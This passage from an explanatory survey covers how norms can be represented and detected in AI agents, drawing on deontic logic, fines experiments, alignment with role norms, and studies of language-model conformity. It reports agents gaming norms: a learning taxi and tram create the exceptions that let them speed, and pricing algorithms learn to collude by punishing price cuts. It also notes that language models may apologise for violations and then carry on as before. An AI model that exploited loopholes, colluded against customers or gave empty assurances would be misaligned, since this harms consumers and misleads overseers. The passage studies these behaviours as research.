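In this system a defeated norm has no further effect, which does not suit every case. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that kindness can make a dishonest act permissible, and that lying is sometimes even required. The act is still dishonest, and that still counts against it. An agent that recorded no violation after telling a kind lie would have no reason to explain itself later.

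### Who owes what to whom

The formula $Op$ leaves out who has to bring $p$ about and who may complain if they fail. The computer scientist Munindar Singh proposed a representation in 2013 that includes both. Each norm has a type, such as commitment or prohibition, and these main parts:

$$N(\text{subject},\ \text{object},\ \text{antecedent},\ \text{consequent}).$$

In a commitment, the subject owes it to the object to bring about the consequent once the antecedent is true. For example, a parent (subject) might owe it to a day-care centre (object) to collect a child by four (consequent) on any day the child attends (antecedent). If the child is still there after four, the parent has violated the commitment, and the centre can hold the parent to account. The teacher who has to stay late is not a party to the commitment, even though the violation affects her.

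Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's grammar of institutions, published in 1995, breaks statements into five parts: who they apply to, a "must", "may" or "must not", the action, the conditions, and an "or else". "Parents collect their children by four" has neither a "must" nor an "or else", and Crawford and Ostrom call it a shared strategy. "Parents *must* collect their children by four" is a norm. Adding "or else they pay 10 shekels" makes it a rule. Their norms therefore carry no formal penalty, whereas Axelrod held that a norm exists only to the extent that people punish violations. Crawford and Ostrom also require that somebody have the job of imposing a rule's "or else", which makes the burden of punishing visible in the representation.

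A designer also has to decide whether violations should be possible. Regimentation makes them impossible, as when a turnstile will not open without a ticket, while enforcement allows them and responds when they occur. Regimentation is more reliable where the designer controls the environment, but it also prevents justified exceptions. For example, a locked door will keep a robot out of a ward even when it is carrying a defibrillator. Regimentation also cannot prevent some violations, such as rudeness.

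Some designs regiment a learning agent by having a supervisor filter out illegal actions before the agent chooses. Alcaraz points out that a step that is legal now may lead to a situation where every option is a violation. An agent that has seen only legal options will not have learned which violations are worse.

### A supervisor for a learning taxi

Alcaraz's own system lets the agent break norms during training. After each action, the supervisor determines which norms apply and sends a signal of −1 for each violation. The agent keeps running estimates of each action's expected reward and expected violations. It selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

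In one of his examples, a taxi sees a customer on a city street with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour and a parking space nearby:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the parking space, which is worth 50 points. If the designer instead subtracted 30 points from the reward for each violation, stopping on the road would be worth 70 points, so the taxi would stop there. A penalty above 40 would prevent this, but only until a more valuable customer came along. Alcaraz therefore advises against mixing violations with rewards. But a large enough penalty produces the same choices as his method if the designer knows the largest possible reward and outcomes are certain.

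Alcaraz's method can be too strict when outcomes are uncertain. A one-in-a-million risk of a parking offence would rule out an action, whatever its reward, if a risk-free alternative existed. He also offers a version with a tolerance, which lets the agent trade violations for reward up to a limit. If the tolerance is 0.3 expected violations, the agent will accept 0.2 expected violations to earn 15 points instead of 10.

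The basic method resembles Raz's idea that norms exclude other reasons, but it excludes every other reason, including a passenger's safety, unless somebody has written an exception. It also treats all violations as equally bad unless the designer ranks or weights the norms.

Alcaraz tested the system in a simulated town on a ten-by-ten grid, where a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger. It had to keep off the pavement, obey the speed limit and avoid stopping on the road, with exceptions to the last two norms. After two million training steps, it had learned to avoid violations and scored 77 of the 79 points possible without one. It lost the other two points because it could not predict when a morning restriction on where it could stop was about to end.

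In a second version, waiting before the pick-up carried no penalty. The taxi reached the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation by waiting until evening, when a taxi with a passenger counted as late and so was allowed to speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside.

To discourage norm avoidance, Alcaraz had the agent also track whether it had caused the exception it was using. He compared several methods on six small test cases. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, so it can make itself late by waiting for extra passengers and then speed. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of the six cases, and three successively more elaborate methods did so in four, five and all six. Alcaraz himself decided which behaviour was correct, and he accepts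 that readers may disagree about one of the cases. The environments were also tiny and fully predictable. The result therefore shows that an agent can follow his definition of norm avoidance, which may not match other people's judgements.

### When a fine becomes a price

Parents who are late to collect a child from day care usually know that they ought to have come earlier. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested what happens to that obligation when it acquires a penalty. They followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The contract said that the centres closed at four but did not mention lateness, and a teacher stayed behind with any child whose parents were late. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about 2.70 dollars) for parents who were ten minutes late or more. They dropped it at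 the start of week 17. The average number of late pick-ups per centre per week was:

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres with a fine and stayed high after the fine ended. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment in ten centres. Lateness again rose under the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The families who were initially late most often increased their lateness the most.

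Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that parents had felt they should not take advantage of a teacher's generosity, and the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. The fine was also close to the market price, since half an hour of babysitting in Israel would have cost between 7.50 and 10 shekels. The second is that the parents were entirely selfish but had feared that a centre might do something drastic, such as expelling the child. They learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data cannot rule out either explanation, so the evidence does not establish the claim in their paper's title.

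A French town had the opposite result. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that Asnières-sur-Seine began to fine late parents at its 32 municipal leisure centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents and justified the fine by the burden on staff. It scaled the fine to the length of the delay and the parents' income, and could exclude children as a last resort. The consultation and justification may have preserved the sense of obligation, while the threat of exclusion showed parents that they could face worse than a fine. The town introduced these measures together, so its figures do not favour either explanation. In later online surveys about an imagined day-care centre, people said that a fine would make them less likely to be late. This is some evidence against the Haifa result, but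 it is weaker than records of real pick-ups.

Deontic logic can express the difference between a fine and a price. In both cases, a parent who is late ought to pay, written $O(\text{pay} \mid \text{late})$. With a fine, the parent also ought not to have been late, so the payment is a contrary-to-duty obligation. With a price, being late is permissible. A reward function that subtracts 10 points for lateness is the same in both cases.

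Suppose that staying at work for another 20 minutes is worth 15 shekels to a parent, and that the guilt of keeping the teacher waiting is as unpleasant as losing 20. The parent comes on time. If the penalty and the guilt add up, as in the formula $g > qP + h$, a fine of 10 makes lateness even less attractive, since 15 is less than 30. But if the fine replaces the guilt, the parent compares 15 with 10 and comes late. If the centre then drops the fine and the guilt does not return, nothing deters the parent from coming late. This fits the pattern in Haifa, although the formula does not predict that guilt will disappear.

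A learning agent feels no guilt that a fine could replace, so the study gives no reason to think that a penalty will make its behaviour worse. But if the agent represents an "ought" only as a negative reward, it is like the parents who regarded the fine as a price. Once it has lost the points, it has no further reason to apologise, repair the damage or report what it did. A programmer who wants it to do these things has to record the violation separately from the reward and specify the duties that follow from it.

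### Norms for an AI system's role

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values, and most alignment methods start from people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes aligning each system with norms suited to its social role instead. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume it knows a person's values, and it leaves hard choices to that person. It lets the person's values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm others on the person's behalf.

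They object to preferences partly because preferences change and people adapt them to oppressive or addictive surroundings. A system that satisfies such preferences may make the surroundings worse. Adding up many people's preferences does not solve this. Most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, even if many of them would think it wrong to offer one. If most people who label training data fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a system that follows the majority will repeat them.

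Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers already use role norms without calling them that. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to favour the kind they chose. Developers usually ask which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless. Someone can judge an answer harmless and still prefer a nastier one, so the data record judgements about a standard rather than personal preferences. This seems right where the instructions name a standard, but it is hard to know how often they do. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), which covers 281 papers, found that researchers often don't specify which normative concept they are using. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, says most widely deployed systems still rely on the assumption that preferences track values, but it cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues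 for this.

A role alone cannot justify its norms. There are standards for being a good debt collector or a good propagandist, and an AI system that met them might do great harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore add that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its norms. They call this approach contractualist, after theories in moral philosophy that justify principles by the agreement of those who must live under them.

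### Norms in force and norms that people could justify

An agent might follow the norms that people around it uphold, or the norms that they could justify to one another. The difference hardly matters for some conventions. Once everyone drives on the right, a driver ought to do so too, and a robot that concluded it should drive on the left would be dangerous. The difference matters more for a program that bargains on behalf of a tenant farmer, because the norm in force, which gives the tenant half the crop, may be unfair.

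The advantage of norms in force is that an agent can observe them and other people rely on them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* focuses on conventions and sanctions for the further reason that aligning AI with values may inevitably mean that one group imposes its values on others. But the norms in force may have been imposed in the same way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many social norms are oppressive, and an agent that followed the local norms would help to enforce them.

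Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several replies to the objection that people will not agree when they negotiate norms. People who disagree can each run their own system if it hardly affects outsiders. Agreeing on a few norms should also be easier than agreeing on how to rank all possible outcomes. Where people have not reached an agreement, a system could follow the norms they *would* agree to.

The first reply does not help with systems that affect many people, where disagreement matters most, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise. The second is plausible. The third is open to Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract does not bind anyone, because nobody has made it. A contractualist can answer that imagining an agreement is a way of testing whether a norm is fair to everyone and involves no promise. That is a reasonable answer in philosophy, but in software somebody has to build a model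 that predicts what people would accept, which may be wrong or biased.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) offers a way to combine the two kinds of norm. It treats existing rules as approximations, which take little effort to apply, of what the affected people would agree to if they had time to negotiate every case. If only emergency vehicles may enter an area, people easily judge that an ordinary car carrying medical staff might still be allowed in, and that an ambulance driver paying a social visit might not. An AI system with more computing power could work out more of these cases and improve on laws that have to be simple.

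Raz thought that an authority is legitimate when people do better by following its directives than by deciding for themselves, and they lose that benefit if they reconsider each time. This suggests caution about letting a robot work out afresh whether it may enter the ward, because it will sometimes get it wrong and the nurses will no longer be able to predict what it does. The robot would also take over the authority's role in von Wright's scheme, so the patients and staff would need some way to overrule it.

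## Testing whether a group of AI agents has a norm

Suppose a hospital's delivery robots all start keeping left in the corridors, although nobody programmed them to. The hospital might want to know whether the robots have formed a norm or keep left only because the charging points are on that side. Some researchers would reject the question because they think only creatures with minds much like ours can have norms.

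### Do norms need a human-like mind?

*A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) describes norms as rules that require, permit or forbid actions independently of any law or institution. People want to comply with these rules as an end in itself, and to punish violators even when they gain nothing by it. Sripada and Stich suggest that humans have two innate mechanisms, one that learns local rules and one that stores them and produces these motives.

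They illustrate the motive to punish with an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. The 240 players could pay to punish one another on the same terms as the students in Abbink's experiment, but here contributions helped the group. Every unit paid in returned 0.4 units to each of the four members. If all four paid in their 20 units, each ended with 32, but a player who paid nothing while the others paid everything ended with 44. The groups changed after every round, so a punisher would not benefit if the offender behaved better later. Even so, 84.3 per cent of the players punished somebody at least once in six rounds, and 34.3 per cent did so five times or more.

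The psychologist Michael Tomasello sets a different requirement, shared intentionality, which is the ability to share intentions with others and represent them. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view that norms grow out of this ability, which children first use to understand each person's part in a joint activity, and later to understand what "we" as a group demand of one another. Bicchieri's definition is also demanding, since it requires beliefs about what other people think one ought to do.

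Westra and Andrews (2022), in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, object that researchers cannot agree on which mental capacity matters, and so cannot agree on what would count as evidence. For example, there are few reports of chimpanzees punishing one another for offences against third parties. Some sceptics conclude that chimpanzees have no norms, but the lack of reports is weak evidence for that under theories that give such punishment a minor role.

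### A definition based on behaviour

Westra and Andrews propose looking for patterns of behaviour before asking about minds. They define a normative regularity as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community". A pattern is socially maintained when other people's reactions, whether punishments or rewards, give individuals an incentive to conform. Queueing is a normative regularity because people object to queue-jumpers. Most people also open doors with their right hand, but this is not a normative regularity because nobody reacts to someone who uses the left. If nobody ever breaks a rule, whether it is a normative regularity depends on how others would react to a violation.

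Social reactions need not be the only thing that maintains a normative regularity. Skiers mostly stay on the marked runs because the runs lead to the lifts and the car park, while leaving them means a hard hike or a risk of avalanches. But the ski patrol also scolds people who go out of bounds, so Westra and Andrews count staying in bounds as a normative regularity.

Researchers can test for social maintenance in animals. In one experiment, low-ranking chimpanzees kept trading a token for carrots, as their group's top female did, even though most had discovered that another token would get them grapes, which they preferred. Westra and colleagues suggest letting the chimpanzees choose both in private and in view of the group. If they chose grapes only in private, the presence of the others was helping to maintain the pattern.

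The definition also covers some unlikely cases. Swarms of hungry Mormon crickets march together for up to two kilometres a day because each cricket tries to eat the one in front, for protein and salt, and to escape the one behind. Westra and Andrews accept that this is a normative regularity, but reply that researchers with narrower interests can add behavioural conditions, such as requiring the pattern to continue after enforcement has stopped.

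Anagnou and Salge adapted this approach to AI in November 2026. They argue that a search for human capacities in language models can only find norms that rest on those capacities, and may miss others. Their definition has three parts:

1. The members of a community show a regularity in their behaviour.
2. The members maintain it socially. This requires that they can affect one another, that each has something at stake, and that they can affect one another's stakes through reward or punishment.
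3. The regularity is one of several possible outcomes, so that similar communities in similar conditions could settle on different ones.

A stake is anything an agent acts as though it cares about. Observers can identify a stake by checking whether the agent changes its behaviour when the stake is under threat, without having to decide whether the agent has feelings.

To find out whether agents affect one another, researchers who can only watch can measure the mutual information between their actions:

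$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is how often one agent does $x$ while the other does $y$, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are how often each does so overall. If two robots each keep left half the time and always choose the same side, their choices share one bit of information. The same is true if both robots are following the same arrow on a screen. To check for this, researchers who can intervene should force one robot to the right and see whether the other changes sides.

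### Three tests for robots that keep left

Each part of the definition gives a test. Suppose engineers simulate the hospital with 20 robots that try to save time, and that lose time whenever two of them meet head-on. They could then proceed as follows:

1. They measure whether the robots' positions in the corridor become more alike. If not, there is no regularity to explain.
2. They remove the means by which the robots affect one another's stakes, here by letting robots pass through each other without delay. If the robots stop keeping left, the delays were maintaining the pattern. If they continue, the engineers check whether delays maintained it earlier in the same group. If so, it still counts, as an internalised human norm does. If not, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the position of the charging points. Anagnou and Salge call this environmental scaffolding.
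3. They restore the delays and run the simulation many times from similar starting points. If some fleets settle on the left and others on the right, keeping left is a norm. If every fleet settles on the left, it is what Anagnou and Salge call social scaffolding, in which the agents maintain the pattern but the way they interact allows only one result.

The removal test can mislead if the engineers stop it too early. When every robot keeps left, head-on meetings don't happen, so the robots can't learn that such meetings no longer delay them. The engineers may have to make a few robots keep right.

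The rerun test needs enough runs to detect rare outcomes. If 5 per cent of fleets would settle on the right, 20 runs would miss this about 36 per cent of the time, and 100 runs less than 1 per cent.

An alternative counts only if a group can reach it from similar starting conditions. The very large groups of language-model agents that Flint and colleagues simulated fail this test because they always settled on the same word, even where everyone using the other word would have been stable. The same convention can be a norm in a small group and social scaffolding in a large one.

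### A speed race and a price war

High-frequency trading firms compete to react first to price changes, because the fastest firm takes the profit. According to a 2015 study by the economist Eric Budish and his colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge use as an example, a new cable cut the round-trip time for signals between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds. Microwave links, which took 8.5 milliseconds, soon made the cable obsolete.

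Investing in speed passes the first two tests. All the firms do it, and because of one another, since a firm without competitors would have no reason to. But it fails the rerun test. If every firm held back, the first to invest in speed would take the profits, and the others could not punish it. Firms in every market that trades continuously therefore end up racing towards the limit of current technology.

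Emilio Calvano and his colleagues (2020) let learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

The same threat of a price war can deter sellers from undercutting each other at several different prices. In an invented example, two sellers each earn 10 a day at a high price. A seller who undercuts the other earns 16 for one day and then 6 a day during a three-day price war, for a total of 34 over the four days, compared with 40 for keeping the price up. At a lower price that earns each seller 9 a day, undercutting brings in 14 on the first day and, after the same price war, a total of 32, compared with 36.

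By Anagnou and Salge's definition, the algorithms have a norm and the trading firms do not. That does not make the algorithms' behaviour better, since their norm is to overcharge customers. The distinction could still matter to a regulator. Budish and his colleagues argue that replacing continuous trading with auctions at short intervals would end the speed race. But if a regulator broke up one pattern of high prices, the algorithms might settle on another.

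### Models that copy a majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a standard line, after actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many people went along with the actors. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues adapted the experiment to four families of small language models. Their prompt listed the answers of one to nine invented participants and then told the model to answer next. Each factual question was one the model had answered correctly on its own, and the invented participants all gave the same wrong answer to it.

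The models often switched to the majority's answer, and did so more often as the majority grew. When the participants gave random answers instead, a Llama 3 model's accuracy hardly fell. This model also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.777 between accuracy and conformity across 57 exam subjects.

A single dissenter often reduces conformity. Adding a participant who gave a different wrong answer clearly reduced it in the Llama and Gemma models. But *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that in one version of the test, Qwen2-72B's conformity rose from 30.0 to 39.9 per cent when one of six participants dissented.

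A model that follows the majority on a factual question may simply be treating the others' answers as evidence. To separate this from a concern for approval, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a question with no right answer. Their prompt told the model that it was in a meeting of 20 people who had to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. It gave the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that several colleagues favoured the other. Bito and colleagues then changed a sentence or two of the prompt and ran each version 120 times on six models:

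| Change to the prompt | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| The ballot is named instead of secret | 4 of 6 |
| The vote will count in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The colleagues will go on working with the model | 4 of 6 |
| The colleagues have seen the room | 5 of 6 |

Only the last change gives the model a reason to think its colleagues know better. The others suggest that it matters what the colleagues, or whoever writes the review, will think of the vote. However, Bito and colleagues ran at least five of the models on settings that produce nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, so 120 repetitions are much weaker evidence than 120 independent votes would be.

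Newer models also conform, but selectively. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fill the blank in ten sentences. The models chose from a list of words, first alone and then after reading what other participants had supposedly chosen. When the others picked a less favoured word that the model sometimes wrote by itself, the model chose that word more often, by 22 percentage points with one other participant and 49 points with ten. When the others picked a word that gave the sentence a largely different meaning, the average shift was about zero. The models moved mainly between words that were already plausible completions for them or that had related meanings, unlike Asch's subjects, who went along with visibly wrong answers.

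### Stakes inherited from training

The models in these studies copy the majority, but Anagnou and Salge argue that such copying is not a norm. The other participants are only lines of text in a prompt, so they cannot react to the model's answer and the model cannot affect them. The removal test cannot be applied here, because no participant could reward or punish the model in the first place.

The model may still act as if something were at stake. Asch's subjects were in a room with people who could think badly of them. A language model has never been in that position, but it has learned from a vast amount of text by people who have. Anagnou and Salge say that it therefore has an emulated stake, meaning that it learned in training to act as though agreement with the group mattered. In the naming game, by contrast, the stake was points offered in the prompt.

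They see two signs of an emulated stake in the conformity studies. Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced conformity. This suggests that the tendency came from earlier training, when the model learned to predict human text. Bito and colleagues' results suggest that the stake is at least partly social.

Another result from Zhu and colleagues counts against this interpretation. When they replaced the list of identical answers with a single sentence saying that all the previous participants had chosen that answer, conformity fell substantially. The majority was just as large, so a model that cared about the majority's approval should have conformed about as much. Some of the copying may therefore be a response to repeated text. Bito and colleagues' comparison of named and secret ballots avoids this problem, because the opinions of the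 agent's colleagues appear equally often in both versions.

A better experiment would put the same models in a real group, where others could reward or punish disagreement, and then run the three tests. Anagnou and Salge warn that researchers should measure the agents' actions rather than their statements, because a language model may apologise for a violation, promise to change, and then carry on as before.

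### Rules that every society has

Requiring that several outcomes be possible seems to exclude some of the most important human norms. Nearly every society forbids sex between members of the nuclear family. If every society were bound to end up with this ban, it would be social scaffolding rather than a norm, even though people feel strongly about it and punish those who break it.

Anagnou and Salge say that the environment usually narrows the options and that norms determine which of the remaining options people choose, though they do not discuss universal rules directly. One of their examples is the distance people keep from strangers. People in warmer countries tend to stand closer, but Hungarians differ markedly from their neighbours in Ukraine and Slovakia.

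Evidence from Sripada and Stich would support this reply. Incest rules vary widely beyond the nuclear family, and some groups forbid marriage to anyone in the same tribe. Even the ban within the nuclear family has exceptions. Brothers and sisters married openly in Roman Egypt and in the royal families of Hawaii and the Inca empire. Rules about violence vary too. The Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America admire displays of bravado in fighting.

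But the verdict then depends on how researchers describe the rule. "Limit violence" may have no alternative, while "do not insult people" clearly has some. Similarly, starving crickets may have no alternative to marching, but different swarms might march in different directions. Researchers should choose the description before they rerun anything, because if they choose it after seeing the results, they could get whichever verdict they wanted.

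A rule could also have no alternatives, however it is described. Suppose agents share a power supply that fails if any agent draws more than 5 kilowatts, and every group without a rule against this soon shuts down. In every group that survives, the agents watch one another and punish any agent that exceeds the limit. These agents seem to have a norm, but they would fail the rerun test.

Westra and colleagues avoid this problem in their framework for animals. They count any socially maintained pattern as a normative regularity, even if it occurs in every community of a species, and have a separate category for those that distinguish one community from another. The same scheme would suit people who monitor AI agents. They could use the removal test to check whether the agents enforce a rule on one another, and the rerun test to check whether the agents might have settled on a different one.

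### Is fine-tuning a kind of enforcement?

Developers fine-tune language models by rewarding answers that people prefer. If rewards for conformity count as social maintenance, a polite model might seem to be following a norm that its trainers enforced.

Anagnou and Salge agree that fine-tuning is social maintenance, but of a special kind. A dog trained with treats already has a stake in getting food, whereas a model's only stake is the one the developer gives it during training. After release the rewards stop, leaving a learned habit that nobody in the model's new surroundings has ever maintained. The habit could become a norm there only if others reacted to the model's behaviour and the model responded. Agents that learn together, as the pricing algorithms did, also change one another's rewards, so they maintain patterns socially during training.

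This answer depends on who belongs to the community. Anagnou and Salge accept that a human norm can outlast its enforcement if the same community once enforced it. A fine-tuned model that stays polite without rewards looks much like a person who has internalised a norm, unless its trainers belong to a different community from the one it now works in. The two communities are hard to separate if the developer keeps retraining the model on its users' ratings, because the users then help shape how later versions behave. Westra and Andrews let the researcher decide where a community's boundaries lie, but the researcher must justify the choice on independent grounds.

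## Choosing a formal representation

Researchers who study a group of agents can apply several definitions of a norm and compare the results, but a programmer has to choose one before the agents start. Suppose several research groups share a computing cluster, and each has an AI agent that decides how long to run its jobs. The written limit is 10 hours per job, but jobs run for 14 hours on average. Most members privately accept up to 12 hours but believe that the others accept 15. Complaints start when a job reaches 20 hours. Longer runs give better results, so each agent runs its jobs for as long as its version of the norm allows.

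### How long may a job run?

The five most direct ways of representing the norm give five different answers:

| What the agent treats as the norm | What it stores | Hours it takes |
|---|---|---|
| An obligation | The written limit | 10 |
| Members' own attitudes | The private view of most members | 12 |
| Average behaviour | The mean length of past jobs | 14 |
| A normative expectation | What members think the others accept | 15 |
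| A rule enforced by sanctions | The length at which complaints start | Just under 20 |

The agent that goes by normative expectations stops at 15 hours only if it never trades the norm against its own gain. A programmer who wants it to weigh the two might use

$$U(x) = x - 0.25\,(x-15)^2,$$

which gives one point for each hour $x$ and subtracts points for departing from 15. Another hour stops being worthwhile when $0.5(x-15) = 1$, so this agent takes 17 hours. That is worth 16 points, compared with 15 points for stopping at 15 hours.

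With this weight, the agent overshoots any target by two hours. If it aimed at 12, it would take 14, which is also the mean. An observer who knew only the mean could not distinguish agents that copy one another from agents that aim at 12 and give in to temptation a little.

The formula also has a bug. It penalises stopping before 15 hours as heavily as going past it, so an agent whose job needs only 5 hours would hold its machines for 15. If 15 hours is meant as a maximum, the programmer should subtract points only for hours above it.

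Someone who regards norms as equilibria would first ask whether 14 hours is a best reply when the others also use 14. Suppose crowding slows everyone down, and an agent that runs for $x$ hours while the others average $y$ gets $x(42-x-y)$ points. Its best reply is $(42-y)/2$ hours, which is 14 when the others use 14, so the pattern is an equilibrium. If longer runs were more valuable and the formula had 48 instead of 42, the best reply to 14 would be 17, and the mean would probably not stay at 14.

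These payoffs also show why the cluster might have a written limit. If everyone used 10 hours, each agent would get 220 points, compared with 196 when everyone uses 14. But when the others keep to 10, a single agent does best by taking 16 hours, which earns it 256 points. If the agents never meet again, the limit can hold only if the expected penalty for breaking it is at least 36 points.

The choice of representation also determines how the cluster's operator can influence the agents. Suppose the operator publishes a survey showing that most members accept only 12 hours. The agent that stores normative expectations will drop from 15 hours to 12, or from 17 to 14 if it uses the formula. The other agents in the table will not react to the survey itself. If the operator instead cuts the written limit to 8 hours, only the agent that stores the obligation will respond directly. If people grow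 tired of complaining, the agent that stores sanctions will stop limiting how long its jobs run.

Even the obligation is incomplete without a definition of a job. An agent with 30 hours of work could submit three 10-hour jobs and comply with the written limit. Whether that is sensible planning or evasion depends on a constitutive rule about what counts as one job.

### Three definitions of a normative multi-agent system

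Computer scientists have argued about which of these systems should be called normative. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) presents the results of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Its first chapter argues that complete agreement on what a norm is would be impossible, and sets out three definitions of a normative system.

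The social definition covers any multi-agent system governed by restrictions on behaviour that agents pass on, actively or passively, and that have a social function. A designer may write these norms, or they may emerge. They should be contextual, meaning they apply only in certain situations, and prescriptive, meaning those who know a norm also know that others can hold them to account for breaking it. They should also be followable, meaning agents are physically able both to comply and to refuse. The written limit and the unwritten 15 hours could both qualify. The chapter also lists some unsolved problems, such as how an agent can tell which context it is in and how to treat an agent that broke a norm it did not know.

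Under the norm-change definition, agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and the system specifies how far they may modify those norms. The definition comes with three guidelines:

- Designers should say whether each agent stores the norms, whether only the specification of the whole system contains them, or neither. The chapter prefers the first option for anyone who wants a narrow concept of a norm, since otherwise every requirement on a program might count as one.
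- Designers should explain why their norms are soft constraints, which agents can break. A train that people can board without a ticket is a clear case. A metro with ticket barriers looks like a hard constraint, but the chapter points out that people can break the barriers.
- Designers should explain why and how norms can change while the system is running. For example, the system could notice that agents often break a norm and let them vote on whether to keep it.

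Such a vote might well set a 12-hour limit on the cluster. The members would also learn what the others think, which they have misjudged so far.

The mechanism design definition describes a system organised by mechanisms that represent, communicate, distribute, detect, create, modify and enforce norms, along with mechanisms for deliberating about norms and detecting violations. Under its two guidelines, designers should always discuss norms as a mechanism in a game-theoretic setting, and should clarify the role of norms in an organisation or institution. For the cluster, this means doing something like calculating the 36-point penalty, then deciding who imposes it and who may grant exceptions.

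The chapter also distinguishes permission from power, using the example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple unless they promise to raise their children in its faith. If he performs the ceremony without the promise, he may face punishment, but the marriage is valid. Similarly, the cluster's scheduler may accept a 14-hour job and return good results, although the rules forbid the job. An agent that assumes an action is permitted because it worked will get such cases wrong.

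The representation also needs to record when each rule applies. Suppose an agent ran a job for 11 hours in May, and the operator replaced the 10-hour limit with a 12-hour one in June. If the operator abrogated the old limit, it still applies to May, and the job was a violation. If the operator annulled it, the limit counts as never having existed. An agent that overwrites the old limit with the new one cannot determine whether the May job was a violation.

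Anagnou and Salge object that the field's definition does not apply to language models, because it presupposes that somebody designed the agents' decision-making. With language models, as with animals, researchers may not know how the agents arrive at their behaviour. This is a serious problem for a designer who wants every agent to store its norms explicitly. It matters less if the norms are in the agents' environment, for example if the cluster's scheduler stored the limit and cut off long jobs.

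### Which kind of social rule to model

Mellema and colleagues give more practical advice. They compare several kinds of social rule and suggest how to program each. One of the colleagues, Frank Dignum, also co-wrote the Dagstuhl chapter.

Habits and rituals are the easiest to represent. A habit is a fixed sequence of actions, so an ordinary planning program for a single agent is enough. Other people may appear in it, like the cashier in a habit of buying breakfast, but the agent does not need to consider their goals. A ritual is also a step-by-step plan, but cues from the other participants trigger the next step.

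For conventions they recommend game theory, but they warn against building the convention itself into the agents' preferences. If a designer gives every agent a preference for walking on the right, the agents will appear to have a convention. But if the designer then switches all but one of them to the left, the last agent will keep walking on the right and collide with the others. It would be better for the agents to prefer walking in a straight line without collisions, with a slight bias to the right to break ties. The convention then follows from the agents' preferences, and a lone agent will adapt to the others.

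If no agent will disobey, norms can be constraints on the agents' plans. Otherwise, the designer has to decide who imposes sanctions. A central monitor is simpler to build and suits laws. Social norms require agents that can detect one another's violations and estimate which of the others care enough to object. Designers can also combine the two by letting agents sanction one another and adding a few agents whose only goal is to punish breaches of the law.

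Social practices are the hardest kind of social rule to program. A social practice is a recurring activity with a shared meaning, such as a family breakfast or a shopping trip with friends. If one person departs from the usual pattern, the others adapt, and nobody is necessarily at fault. Mellema and colleagues suspect that other social rules develop from practices, but suggest that programmers might start with tightly constrained rules, such as norms and rituals.

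They also conclude that game theory is of little use for anything except conventions, which seems too strong. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Dagstuhl guideline that designers should always discuss norms in a game-theoretic setting. Bicchieri's utility function puts a social norm into the payoffs of a game, and the cluster's payoffs determined how large a penalty the written limit needs, although the number 10 did not come from game theory.

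A rule can also change from one kind to another. When the Netherlands raised the speed limit on some motorways from 120 to 130 kilometres an hour, many drivers kept to 120, at least at first. A programmer who had modelled the old limit purely as a law would have expected them all to speed up.

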